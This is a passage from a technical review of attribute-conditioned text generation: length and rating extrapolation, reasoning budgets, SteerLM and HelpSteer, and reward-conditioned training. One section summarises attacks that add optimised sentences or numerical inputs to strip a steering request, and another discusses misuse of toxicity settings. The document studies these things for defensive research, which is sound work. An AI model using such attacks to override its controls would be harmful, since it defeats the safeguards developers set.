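The learned embedding fails because the network stores a separate row of values for each length, and a 12-word example changes only the row for 12. No training example has 25 words, so the row for 25 keeps its random starting values, which don't indicate that 25 is larger than 20 or close to 24. With this input, the LSTM's mean squared error on the longer requests was 196.3, or a typical miss of 14 words.

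When the input is a raw number, the network multiplies it by weights that every training example has helped to adjust, so 25 acts like a slightly larger 20. The network doesn't have to rely on an untrained embedding row for the new value. The LSTM's mean squared error fell to 0.1.

The length models also had the advantage of receiving, at every step, a running count of the words written so far. A network with both numbers can learn to stop when the count reaches the request, which is the same rule for 15 words as for 25. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a raw number would be enough without the count. The Decision Transformer's shrinking target gives an agent similar information.

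The raw number did not always work, even with the count. Copying it many times helped the LSTM but made the Transformer's results much worse. When paraphrasing a question at a requested length, the LSTM still hit 94.9 per cent of the longer lengths, but the Transformer hit only 1.1 per cent, less than it did with a learned embedding.

Requests for short sentences were also harder to meet than requests for long ones. After training on sentences of 7 to 30 words, the LSTM given the length as a raw number produced the exact length only 15 per cent of the time when asked for fewer than 7 words, and the Transformer never did. The LSTM missed by only about two words, but that is a large share of a five-word sentence.

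### Requests for harsher reviews

Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick ran a similar test with restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. They trained on reviews with two to five stars, then requested one-star reviews. Accuracy ranged from 1 to 37 per cent, depending on the network and the form of the input.

These figures understate the models' performance. A classifier judged the star rating of each output, and it correctly rated only 65 per cent of real reviews, so even a perfect model might have scored no higher. The same networks scored only 39 to 49 per cent on the ratings they had trained on, so their best result outside the training range is close to their performance within it.

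The LSTM with a learned embedding did worst. When asked for one-star reviews, it was right 1 per cent of the time, with a mean squared error of 15.8. The largest possible squared error is (5 − 1)² = 16, so the classifier must have given nearly all the other reviews five stars. With the copied raw number, the LSTM was right 35 per cent of the time and its mean squared error was 1.7, so its misses were mostly reviews with two or three stars.

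A 25-word sentence needs the same vocabulary and grammar as a 20-word one, and a program can count the words as the model writes. A one-star review, however, may need words such as "disgusting" that rarely appear in reviews with more stars, and no simple count shows whether a half-written review is negative enough. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick therefore expected unseen words and phrases to be the main obstacle.

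In their third task, the networks had to paraphrase a question and change its wording by a requested amount, on a scale from 0 to 10. This task falls between the other two because a program can calculate the amount of change from the words, but the paraphrase also has to keep the question's meaning. After training on values up to 7, the LSTM's mean squared error on higher requests was 23.6 with a learned embedding and 7.1 with the raw number. Within the training range, it was a little over 3 for both.

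### Repeated small edits

Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, tried to go beyond the training range without requesting a specific value there. Their models started with a real Yelp review that scored between 2 and 4 and rewrote it to move its score past a target. Targets of 2.5 and 3.5 were inside the training range, while 1.5 and 4.5 were outside it. A separate network trained on the full range of reviews evaluated the results.

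Padmakumar and colleagues built training examples by blanking out short stretches of a review and having a language model fill the gaps. A scorer trained only on reviews rated between 2 and 4 then rated each version. They kept pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.4 and labelled each pair "increase" or "decrease". Their editing model learned to make one such change at a time, and at run time it edited the review ten times in a row. In one variant, it generated five candidates at each step and kept the one that the scorer rated best.

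The table compares the editor with two other methods. The score-conditioned model receives the desired score as text and rewrites the review in one step. Genhance converts a review into a list of numbers, shifts the sentiment part of that list in the desired direction, and converts the result back into text.

| Method | Above 3.5 | Below 2.5 | Above 4.5 | Below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-conditioned model | 78.0% | 76.6% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
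| Genhance | 98.2% | 83.3% | 48.2% | 29.1% |
| Repeated edits | 97.6% | 91.8% | 44.6% | 30.5% |
| Repeated edits, with scorer | 94.3% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 58.2% |

A model trained only on scores up to 4 has no examples of requests for 4.5, but it does have examples of requests to "increase" the score. Changing "good" to "very good" might raise a review from 3.5 to 3.8, and the same kind of change can raise another from 4.1 to 4.4. If each edit adds less than 0.4, a review that starts at 3 needs at least four edits to pass 4.5. The model's input gradually moves outside the training range over these edits, but the request stays within it.

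The comparison isn't entirely fair to the direct request. The score-conditioned model learned from the same pairs of nearly identical reviews, so a request for 4.5 often required a much larger edit than any in training, as well as a new score. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on larger edits might have improved its results. Repetition and selection also account for part of the difference. A program that filled random gaps ten times, keeping the best-scoring version each time, passed the outer targets in 32 per cent of cases.

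Repeated editing also gives the user less control. "Increase" specifies a direction but no target value, much like a request for a better-than-average action. The scorer is unreliable outside its training range, so the program can't detect when a review has reached 4.5 and instead stops after ten edits.

Results on proteins show how quickly success can fall as a target moves away from the training data. One task was to make a human protein more stable, which means lowering its energy score. The training data went down to −4. With the scorer, the editor got the score below −5 in 36.1 per cent of attempts, below −6 in 9.8 per cent and below −7 in 1.9 per cent. A second task used a viral protein whose training examples all had fitness below 0. Of the edited proteins, 22.3 per cent scored above 0, but only 0.2 per cent scored above 2.

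### Letting a search supply the missing examples

A single large step can also work if the training data contain large steps. In *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains*, Hager, Khan and colleagues (2025) applied a random search to the same tasks. The search made small changes to a text and tended to keep the improvements. After about 500 steps per review, it had moved 81 per cent of the reviews past the outer targets. The researchers then trained a model on pairs, each containing a starting review and the best version the search had found.

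This model passed the outer targets 73 per cent of the time in one step, compared with 61 per cent for the ten-step editor with its scorer. The search had added reviews beyond the original range to the training data, so the model no longer had to extrapolate as far. On the protein stability task, however, the model went well beyond its search data, passing −5 in 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 27 per cent for the search.

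The exact size of these gains is uncertain. Hager and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of the ten-step editor using its released code, and its developers told them that the procedure varies a lot from run to run.

Hager and colleagues also point out that a modern assistant can write a highly positive review when prompted, and has almost certainly trained on such reviews. But a model that can write a five-star review may still not connect such a review with the label "5" if no fine-tuning example had that label.

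### Numbers written as text

SteerLM and similar methods give the model the requested number as text. The model already has trained embeddings for the digits, so an unfamiliar number doesn't feed random values into the network.

*Hansel* (Song, Lee and Ko, 2024) fine-tuned Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to write text of a requested length. One version received the target only in the prompt. The other also wrote hidden markers at regular intervals, such as every ten words, to count down the words remaining. The table gives each version's average distance from the target length, in words, on a dataset of everyday conversations.

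| Target length | Target in the prompt | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 50 words | 2.01 | 0.43 |
| 80 words | 7.15 | 0.79 |
| 130 words | 18.51 | 2.07 |

A version trained without target lengths wrote replies of about 7 words on average, so 130 words was far outside the usual range. The prompt alone brought the model within 15 per cent of that target, much closer than the learned embeddings came in Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick's test. The countdown removed most of the remaining error, probably for the same reason that the running count helped in that test. The countdown was less reliable on a dataset of conversations about bookings, where the average miss at 130 words was 7.47.

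Large commercial models also have trouble with exact lengths. In tests, *Length Value Model* (2026) found that closed-source models missed exact token targets by 66 to 135 per cent on average. The paper proposes adding a second network that estimates how much text is still to come, so that the program can favour tokens that fit the requested length. This reduced the average miss of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, from 71 to 44 per cent.

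*LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark for length instructions, found that models followed requests for 16,384 and 32,768 words even less well than shorter ones, although most of the models could in principle produce that much text.

Fine-tuning data can also limit how long a model's outputs are. *LongWriter* (2024) trained three models on data that excluded responses longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, respectively. Their longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The 1,000-word filter removed only 2 per cent of the data and the 2,000-word filter only 0.1 per cent, so a small number of long examples can determine a model's maximum output length.

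### Reasoning budgets

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and users often want to limit its length to save time or money. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a small model on maths problems that ended with an instruction to think for a given number of tokens. The model earned reward for a correct answer and lost some for each token above or below the request. Training requests ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens and test requests from 512 to 3,600, so the test requests were all within the training range.

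On maths problems, the average length was within about 3 per cent of the request. This average understates the model's errors, because answers that were too long cancelled out answers that were too short. The root mean squared error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18 per cent. On unfamiliar subjects, the average length was off by 21 per cent for general reasoning and 41 per cent for general knowledge. A model can therefore have trained on a requested length without having learned to produce it for a new kind of prompt.

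Without such training, a stated budget has a weaker effect. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school maths problems when the prompt set a budget of 256, and 735 when the budget was 1,024. A fourfold increase in the budget thus produced only 70 per cent more reasoning. The prompt asked the model to stay under the budget, and the model exceeded only the shorter one.

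Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Budget Internalization* with Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths. The model's reasoning averaged 27,300 tokens when the prompt mentioned no budget, 23,400 when it stated a budget of 4,000, and the same with a budget of 16,000. Mentioning a budget shortened the reasoning a little, but the size of the budget made no visible difference.

After training with the 4,000-token statement in every prompt, the model averaged 2,500 tokens when the prompt included the statement and 5,600 when it didn't. Its accuracy was also lower with the statement, at 38.3 per cent compared with 52.2 per cent without it.

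A model can also learn a limit that nobody requests. In their main experiment, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, cutting off every response at 4,000 tokens and giving no reward to unfinished answers. The prompts didn't mention the limit. The trained model was 34.8 percentage points more accurate than the original when allowed 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points less accurate when allowed 64,000, because it used only about 5,000 on average. Prompting it to keep thinking added roughly 2,600 tokens but did not improve its accuracy on competition maths.

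A further test suggests that the absence of long examples was not enough to cause this. Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on two sets of its own correct solutions, all under about 4,000 tokens. The reasoning in the first set had ended naturally, while in the second a program had cut off longer reasoning and prompted for an answer. With 64,000 tokens available, the model trained on the first set scored 83.0 per cent, slightly above the original model, but the one trained on the second scored only 40.4 per cent.

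The natural solutions came from problems that needed little reasoning, so they didn't teach the model to be brief on hard ones. The truncated solutions gave short reasoning for problems on which the model usually reasons for longer. This seems to conflict with *LongWriter*, where removing long responses shortened the outputs. The results may differ because Qwen3.5-4B could already reason at length before the extra training, while the models in *LongWriter* were still learning to answer instructions.

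In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing new budgets. Their program inserts a marker into the reasoning after each eighth of the budget, so the same eight markers appear whether the budget is 2,000 tokens or 10,000. They fine-tuned a small model on solutions with many different budgets, then trained it with reinforcement learning at budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, in that order.

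| Budgets used so far in reinforcement learning | Answers that kept to 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 62.8% |
| 6,000, 4,000 and 3,000 | 66.4% |
| 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 | 86.8% |

Training on nearby budgets helped, but the largest gain came from training on the requested budget itself. A budget of 2,000 tokens was not completely new, however, because the earlier fine-tuning had included many short solutions. After training only on a budget of 6,000 tokens, the model also stayed within a budget of 10,000 tokens 85.6 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of extrapolation because a higher limit is easier to stay under.

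### Unseen combinations

Models can fail to deliver several requested attributes at once even when every combination occurs in training, so a test of unseen combinations needs a baseline from seen ones. Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) provide one in *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*. They trained models to describe a photograph in one sentence, with basic or advanced vocabulary, simple or complex grammar, and either 10–14 or 20–24 words. All eight combinations were equally common in the fine-tuning data.

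On new photographs, the fully trained model with 4 billion parameters met the vocabulary request least often, at 65 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for grammar and 96 per cent for length (within two words). It met all three requests together 60.5 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent before training. Multiplying the trained model's three separate rates gives about 60 per cent, so combining the requests seems to have caused no extra failures.

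Researchers test models on unseen attribute combinations by leaving a few combinations out of training, as in the Hold-Out protocol from *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024). Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) address the same problem in dialogue in *Seen to Unseen*. They add a training term that pushes the model to represent each attribute separately so that it can recombine them, and they report that this worked on two benchmarks.

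The form of the request also affects how well a model handles new combinations of attributes. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) trained models on requests for a topic and a length but never mentioned length for one topic, such as sports, then tested them on requests for sports texts of a particular length. A model that received the request as an ordinary sentence did almost as well as it did on familiar combinations. FUDGE, in which a separate classifier steers the language model token by token, lost much of its accuracy and produced poor text.

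This was an easy test, because the sports texts stayed in the training data and only their length labels were missing. The model could still learn what short and long sports texts look like. Topic and length are also easy to combine, since a sports report can be any length. A model that passes this test could still fail when the requested values conflict, or when no training text has both values.

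## Language models aligned by attribute conditioning

SteerLM, which NVIDIA released in 2023, is meant for a general assistant that has to handle any prompt and several requested values at once. Dong and colleagues designed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an assistant writes responses, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Models trained with SteerLM give better answers than models trained on the same conversations without labels, but there is much less evidence that users get the values they request.

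### The four steps of SteerLM

Dong and colleagues build an assistant in four steps:

1. They train an attribute predictor on Open Assistant, where volunteers scored each response. It predicts seven attributes on a scale from 0 to 9: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness.
2. The predictor labels all the training conversations. These include 348,600 from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset without attribute scores of its own.
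3. A language model goes through attribute-conditioned fine-tuning on the labelled conversations.
4. The fine-tuned model writes new responses, the predictor scores them, and the model trains again on the results.

In the fourth step, Dong and colleagues choose which labels to request by listing every combination that occurs in the training data and keeping only those with quality 9. They draw a combination from this list at random, giving each the same chance however rare it is, and place it before a training prompt. Each new response gets the labels the predictor assigns it, not the ones requested. If the requested quality is 9 and the predictor gives the response a 6, the response becomes an example of quality 6.

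The rule keeps the model from training on combinations that never occur in the dataset, but it doesn't check whether a combination occurs with similar prompts. Quality 9 and humour 9 may come from a conversation about jokes and then be paired with a question about tax, even though the data contain no similar example. In the second round, the model is also never asked for low-quality answers, so the round adds few examples of them.

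### Better answers from labelled data

Dong and colleagues measured quality with the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts that range from coding to role-play. GPT-4 read two models' answers to each prompt and marked each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers always requested 9 for quality and helpfulness from SteerLM, and 0 for every other attribute. The table shows the marks for a 43-billion-parameter model as they added parts of the method. Both columns of marks are totals out of 800.

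| Version | Its marks | ChatGPT 3.5's marks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 528.5 | 663.5 | 79.7% |
| Human labels | 619.5 | 644.0 | 96.2% |
| Only the 3,400 examples rated highest | 634.75 | 646.75 | 98.1% |
| Predicted labels | 649.75 | 632.5 | 102.7% |
| HH-RLHF and a small dataset added | 646.0 | 623.25 | 103.7% |
| Second round on its own responses | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2% |

Human labels made the largest difference, but a model trained only on the 3,400 examples with the highest quality ratings did slightly better still. In that subset the quality label never varies, so the model can't have learned anything from it. A model can therefore score well on this benchmark by learning to write good answers, without learning to follow a range of requests.

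Replacing human labels with predicted ones added 4.6 percentage points. Dong and colleagues credit the predictor with removing noise, because volunteers misread guidelines and some mark more strictly than others. That is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out other causes. The predictor may also give more consistently high scores to features that GPT-4 rates highly, such as length. The two models may also have trained on different texts, since the earlier one used only the 3,400 best.

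About half of the 4.6 points also came from GPT-4 giving ChatGPT 3.5 lower marks, presumably for the same answers. If those marks had stayed at 646.75, the ratio would have risen only to 100.5 per cent. When Dong and colleagues added HH-RLHF, their model's marks fell, but the ratio rose because ChatGPT 3.5's marks fell further.

Twelve volunteers also ranked answers from three of the models without knowing which model wrote each answer. Their rankings imply that SteerLM's answer would beat ChatGPT 3.5's 59 per cent of the time, although the confidence intervals of the two models' ratings overlap.

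SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, which may have raised the scores it gave SteerLM. SteerLM's lead over the next-best model was somewhat smaller with human judges (59 rating points instead of 74), so Dong and colleagues think the bias was slight. But length was not one of the seven attributes, so a user who wanted a short, top-quality answer had no way to ask for one.

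### Requests for toxicity and humour

Dong and colleagues tested how well SteerLM's toxicity could be controlled, using 100 hostile prompts from Anthropic's red-team dataset, in which people try to provoke an assistant into harmful replies. They chose prompts from the conversations with the worst replies. The Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, then scored SteerLM's replies from 0 to 1.

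| Requested toxicity | Average measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The average score rose with the requested toxicity, so the label had some effect. But it rose by only 0.04 from the lowest request to the highest, and the replies to a request for maximum toxicity were still mostly inoffensive. At toxicity 0, the model was about as polite as ChatGPT 3.5, which scored 0.066.

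An average can hide a few extreme replies. If 95 of the 100 replies still scored 0.063 and the other five scored 0.9, the average would be 0.105, almost exactly the measured value. A small increase in every reply's score would give the same average. Dong and colleagues report only averages, so their results can't distinguish between the two cases.

Toxic examples may have been too rare. The people and models that wrote the training responses were mostly trying to help, so few responses are likely to be abusive. As with the rare short answer about gravity, this matters if some labels are wrong. Suppose one response in 1,000 is abusive and always gets toxicity 9, and the predictor also gives a 9 to one polite response in 100, perhaps because it quotes an insult. Polite responses then outnumber abusive ones ten to one among the examples labelled 9, so a model asked for toxicity 9 gives an abusive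 reply about 9 per cent of the time.

The requested labels may also have contradicted each other. SteerLM's default request sets violence and inappropriateness to 0 and quality to 9. Dong and colleagues describe changing only the toxicity value, so the request was probably for a reply that was as toxic as possible but entirely appropriate. Few if any training examples can have had that combination of labels, and the model may have followed the six labels that specified a good answer over the toxicity label.

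Perspective may also have missed part of the change, because it measures rude or insulting language and can give a low score to a polite reply that explains how to hurt someone. The base model's earlier training on 1.1 trillion tokens may have outweighed a few epochs of fine-tuning.

Some simple tests would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers could count the training examples with each toxicity label, run their own predictor on the replies, and repeat the test with violence and inappropriateness also set to 9. If the predictor gave the replies a 9 and Perspective didn't, the problem would be the label rather than the model's response to it.

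The evidence on humour comes from two prompts. The first is the request for a joke, which the model refused at humour 6 or lower. The second is a request for a good way to spend a day. At humour 0 to 3 the model gave a long list of activities, and at 6 it added a remark about brushing your teeth. At 9 it replied, "By spending it with you, of course!" This reply is funnier but omits the list, even though helpfulness was still set to its default of 9.

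### Attributes that change together

Wang and colleagues collected HelpSteer partly because Open Assistant's labels didn't let users control length or accuracy. In their data, helpfulness correlates at 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence, but only 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. These four attributes together account for 73 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. Length and complexity are therefore easier to vary separately from helpfulness than correctness is, as in HelpSteer2.

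A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, trained with these labels, did respond to requests for length. As Wang and colleagues raised the requested verbosity, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity had a much weaker effect. The answers' reading difficulty, measured with a standard formula, ranged only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1. Wang and colleagues did not have raters or the predictor score these answers, so the steering error is unknown. They also did not report whether the short answers were as helpful as the long ones.

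They also removed one label at a time and retrained the model. MT Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model gives to true answers.

| Label removed | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | School grade | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 8.7 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 8.6 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 9.0 | 1,175 |
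| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 8.3 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 8.0 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 8.3 | 1,022 |
| All labels | 6.29 | 0.493 | 7.9 | 604 |

Wang and colleagues point out that removing a label worsens the measure that corresponds to it, and conclude that the model uses each label effectively. This fits complexity and verbosity. Of the five labels, removing complexity lowered the school grade of the responses most, and removing verbosity shortened them most. It fits correctness less well, because removing that label lowered the TruthfulQA score less than removing coherence, complexity or verbosity did. The correctness label therefore wasn't the main thing keeping the model truthful. Removing helpfulness made the model more truthful, which suggests that pursuing helpfulness makes it somewhat less accurate.

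The last column shows a side effect. Even without a verbosity label, the model wrote answers of 1,022 characters, compared with 604 for the model trained on no labels. Requests for high values of the other attributes must account for most of the extra length.

### What a 4 means

Wang and colleagues set helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity all to 4 for these tests. A verbosity of 4 is about 2.7 standard deviations above the HelpSteer average, and a complexity of 4 is also rare, so the standard request combined two rare values.

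The same setting didn't work with the newer dataset, HelpSteer2, whose responses are three times as long on average, at 1,493 characters. Wang and colleagues got better answers by setting complexity and verbosity to 2, close to the dataset's average for both, and keeping the other three values at 4. The scale and the attribute definitions had hardly changed, but the examples had, and a model learns what a 4 looks like from its examples. A user who switches models can't assume that the same numbers will produce similar text.

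### Training on the requested values

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues propose SteerLM 2.0 to enforce the requested values, which the original method doesn't do. NVIDIA's developer tutorial, *SteerLM 2.0*, gives the same purpose. The new method starts with a model trained using the original SteerLM and trains it further on requests.

The target is the ideal conditioned model given by Bayes' rule. Calculating it requires the probability that a response earns the requested labels, but the attribute predictor gives only a single score. Wang and colleagues therefore convert the score into probabilities using a beta distribution, a bell-like curve over a fixed range. If the predictor gives a response 3 out of 4 and the range is divided into five equal bins, the response has about a 64 per cent chance of earning a 3, a 31 per cent chance of a 4 and a 5 per cent chance of anything lower.

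For each prompt and request, the original SteerLM model writes ten responses. Each response gets a weight

w = P(labels | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt) / Q′(response | prompt, labels),

where Q′ is the probability under the original SteerLM model. Dividing by Q′ corrects for the fact that this model wrote the samples and so favours some responses already. The program scales the ten weights to add up to 1 and compares each one with the share that the model in training currently gives that response. It then makes a response more probable if its weight exceeds its share, and less probable if the weight is smaller.

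When training starts, the model is identical to the original, so every response has a share of 0.1. A response with a weight of 0.4 gets a push of +0.3, and one with a weight of 0.02 gets a push of −0.08. The pushes disappear when the shares match the weights. Ordinary SteerLM has no equivalent of the negative push, because it only makes each response it trains on more probable.

The method can only choose among responses that the original model writes. If a request is rare and none of the ten samples comes close to it, the weights still add up to 1, so training promotes a response that doesn't match the request. The target is also imprecise, because a response scored 3 has a 31 per cent chance of counting as a 4. Even a model that matched the target perfectly would often answer a request for 4 with a response scored 3.

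Wang and colleagues compared SteerLM 2.0 with other ways of training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, including direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse response, and PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. The comparison used several tests of helpfulness, including AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard.

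| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 came first on MT Bench, where many prompts contain several instructions. On the other three tests it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, though the differences on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are within or close to the margin of error. Wang and colleagues used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so its scores are probably slightly too high for every method.

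The labels helped more when the training responses varied in quality. SteerLM raised the MT Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 with Open Assistant as the training data, but only from 7.96 to 8.17 with mostly excellent responses written by a stronger model.

Wang and colleagues trained and tested SteerLM 2.0 with only one set of requested values (4, 4, 4, 2 and 2), so these results measure the quality of answers to that request and not the steering error the method was built to reduce. They explain that the method should in theory sample many combinations of values, but that they were aiming for good responses here. NVIDIA's training format accepts any attribute string with each prompt, so a developer could measure steering error by training on a range of requests and comparing the values requested with the scores achieved.

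### Requests for the highest reward

Other researchers have conditioned language models on a reward instead of named attributes. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small models to suggest replies for customer service staff. They labelled each training reply a success if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of how close its meaning was to the human's actual reply, and a failure otherwise. At run time, they always requested success.

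| Dataset | All replies, no request | Successful replies only | Request for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail support | 28.5% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Travel and other bookings | 16.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| Cinema tickets | 45.0% | 45.3% | 46.0% |

The models failed more than half the time, even though success was common enough in the data and the request was simple. The likely reason is that the label depends on what one particular person said, which the model doesn't have access to. One human agent might offer an extension where another would ask for the customer's name, and both replies may be sensible. Human judges gave the conditioned model's replies 2.85 out of 3 for relevance but only 2.36 for similarity to the original.

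Conditioning helped most when data were scarce. With a fifth of the retail data, requesting success gave 29.9 per cent, compared with 28.1 per cent for training only on successful replies. Conditioning also beat PPO on all three datasets. Sodhi and colleagues note that the method needs training examples with high rewards, but they didn't test an out-of-range request because a label with two values doesn't allow one.

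In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) requested scores much closer to the limits of their training data. They scored responses with separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, rescaled each model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrote them into the prompt to one decimal place. Users specify how much each quality matters to them, and a formula converts these weights into the scores to request.

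With two qualities, any weight of at least 0.5 becomes a request for the maximum, about 4 standard deviations above average. A smaller weight gives a proportionally lower request. A user who gives helpfulness 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3 requests +4.0 and +0.8, while one who weights them equally requests +4.0 for both.

If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one response in 30,000 would reach +4 on a given quality. If the two scores were also independent, about one in a billion would reach +4 on both, and the dataset has only 160,000 prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, which makes high scores on both even rarer. The combination in the equal-weight request is therefore almost certainly missing from the training data, at least at first.

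Yang and colleagues address the shortage by having the model write its own examples. They request the maximum for every quality but one, score the responses, and discard any that fall below a threshold on all qualities at once. The model then trains on the remaining responses, labeled with their scores. In their tests, average rewards showed a better trade-off between the qualities than RLHF achieved. Training with two such rounds took 153 hours of processor time in total, compared with 1,477 for RLHF. The first stage alone, which doesn't use the model's own examples, took 54 hours and also gave a good trade-off.

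They judged the method by how good a trade-off it reached between rewards, not by how closely each pair of achieved rewards matched the request. For a single reward, they did compare requested and achieved values and found a positive correlation. They argue that the model has the potential to extrapolate to larger requests, but a correlation doesn't show how far the achieved rewards were from the requested ones. A request for +4.0 seems to work mainly as a request for a higher reward. The same reward models supplied the training labels and scored the results, so the tests would miss any bias in those models.

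Yang and colleagues suggest that SteerLM's small set of whole numbers could make it harder for a model to extrapolate to higher values. They didn't train the same model with coarse and fine labels to test this. Both methods write their numbers as text, so the advantage Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick found for raw numerical input doesn't directly apply.

### Labels from the start of training

SteerLM adds labels after a model has learned from a large amount of unlabelled text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added labels from the start of training. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 3.3 billion tokens, placing a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on its score from a toxicity classifier. At run time, they requested only "good" text.

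The average toxicity of the model's unprompted text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Marking each sentence worked much better than marking whole documents. Training with labels throughout also reduced toxicity far more than ordinary training followed by fine-tuning with the same labels. This supports the idea that a base model's habits limited SteerLM's control over toxicity, although Korbak and colleagues asked for less toxicity, not more. They used only two labels, with no values between or beyond them, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained this way would follow a scale.

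Castillo and colleagues built on this work with Mancelle-3B, a 2026 model whose users mark groups of text features as wanted or unwanted. The model receives these marks through a separate part of the network, which the text can't alter. This design responds to a weakness of ordinary conditioning, in which a request is just more text that later text can override.

For comparison, another model of similar size was fine-tuned to follow a SteerLM-style list of the same features with levels. A language model judged how strongly the answers expressed 100 concepts from the AxBench benchmark. Mancelle-3B expressed them more strongly than the SteerLM-style model, and a third model, fine-tuned to follow the request as a plain instruction, expressed them more strongly still.

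The separate channel mattered more when someone tried to undo the request. Castillo and colleagues used a program to search for sentences that would remove the concept from the reply when added to the user's prompt. Mancelle-3B kept 92 per cent of its original concept score, compared with 85 per cent for the model with plain instructions and 73 per cent for the SteerLM-style model. Against stronger attacks that optimised the input numerically, Mancelle-3B kept at least 81 per cent, while the two fine-tuned models kept 33 to 42 per cent. An attacker who could write directly into Mancelle-3B's internal layers still removed most of the effect.

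An on-or-off feature can't take an out-of-range value. Many of the requests were probably new combinations of features, since 844 groups allow far more combinations than any dataset contains. But the main results don't separate new combinations from ones seen in training, so they don't show how much new combinations hurt performance.

### Who may set toxicity

Dong and colleagues think requests for toxic or violent text are legitimate in some settings. A game may need a villain who insults the player, and safety testers may need hostile text to try on other models. They recognise that malicious users could exploit the same control, so they suggest letting users adjust only some attributes and opening the rest to people who demonstrate an acceptable use. More generally, they would rather give developers explicit control over a model's values than impose values that developers can't change.

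Yang and colleagues see the same danger in every method that conditions on rewards, because a user can request a harmful value as easily as a good one. They recommend extra checks and filters. SteerLM responds only weakly to requests for toxicity, but that offers little protection. A low average can still include a few seriously abusive replies, and any improvement in control would make such requests more effective.

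A developer who doesn't want anyone to set toxicity can leave the setting out. In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, by Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), the developer chooses what share of outputs must pass a toxicity check. Training then penalises the model for differing from the nearest behaviour that meets this limit. Meng and colleagues prefer this to deleting toxic texts, because a model that has never seen toxic prompts may respond badly to them. Their model can still learn to recognise toxic language, and it has no run-time toxicity setting for a malicious user to raise. Because the limit is fixed in training, the maker of the game with the villain would need a different model.

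## Tests of general-purpose assistants

Users of a general-purpose assistant make requests in ordinary words, such as "make this more formal", or choose a product setting. The assistant may never have been trained on attribute labels, and outsiders seldom know how often a combination of values occurred in its training data. Tests of these assistants can therefore show whether users get what they ask for, but not why a request failed.

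### Measuring a miss in several attributes

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested how well models rewrite a text on request. They used fixed formulas to score each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so errors by raters could not affect the results. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on average sentence length and syllables per word. Formality rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Each score runs from 0 to 1 across the range of ordinary texts, which for reading difficulty is US school grades 2.8 to 12.9.

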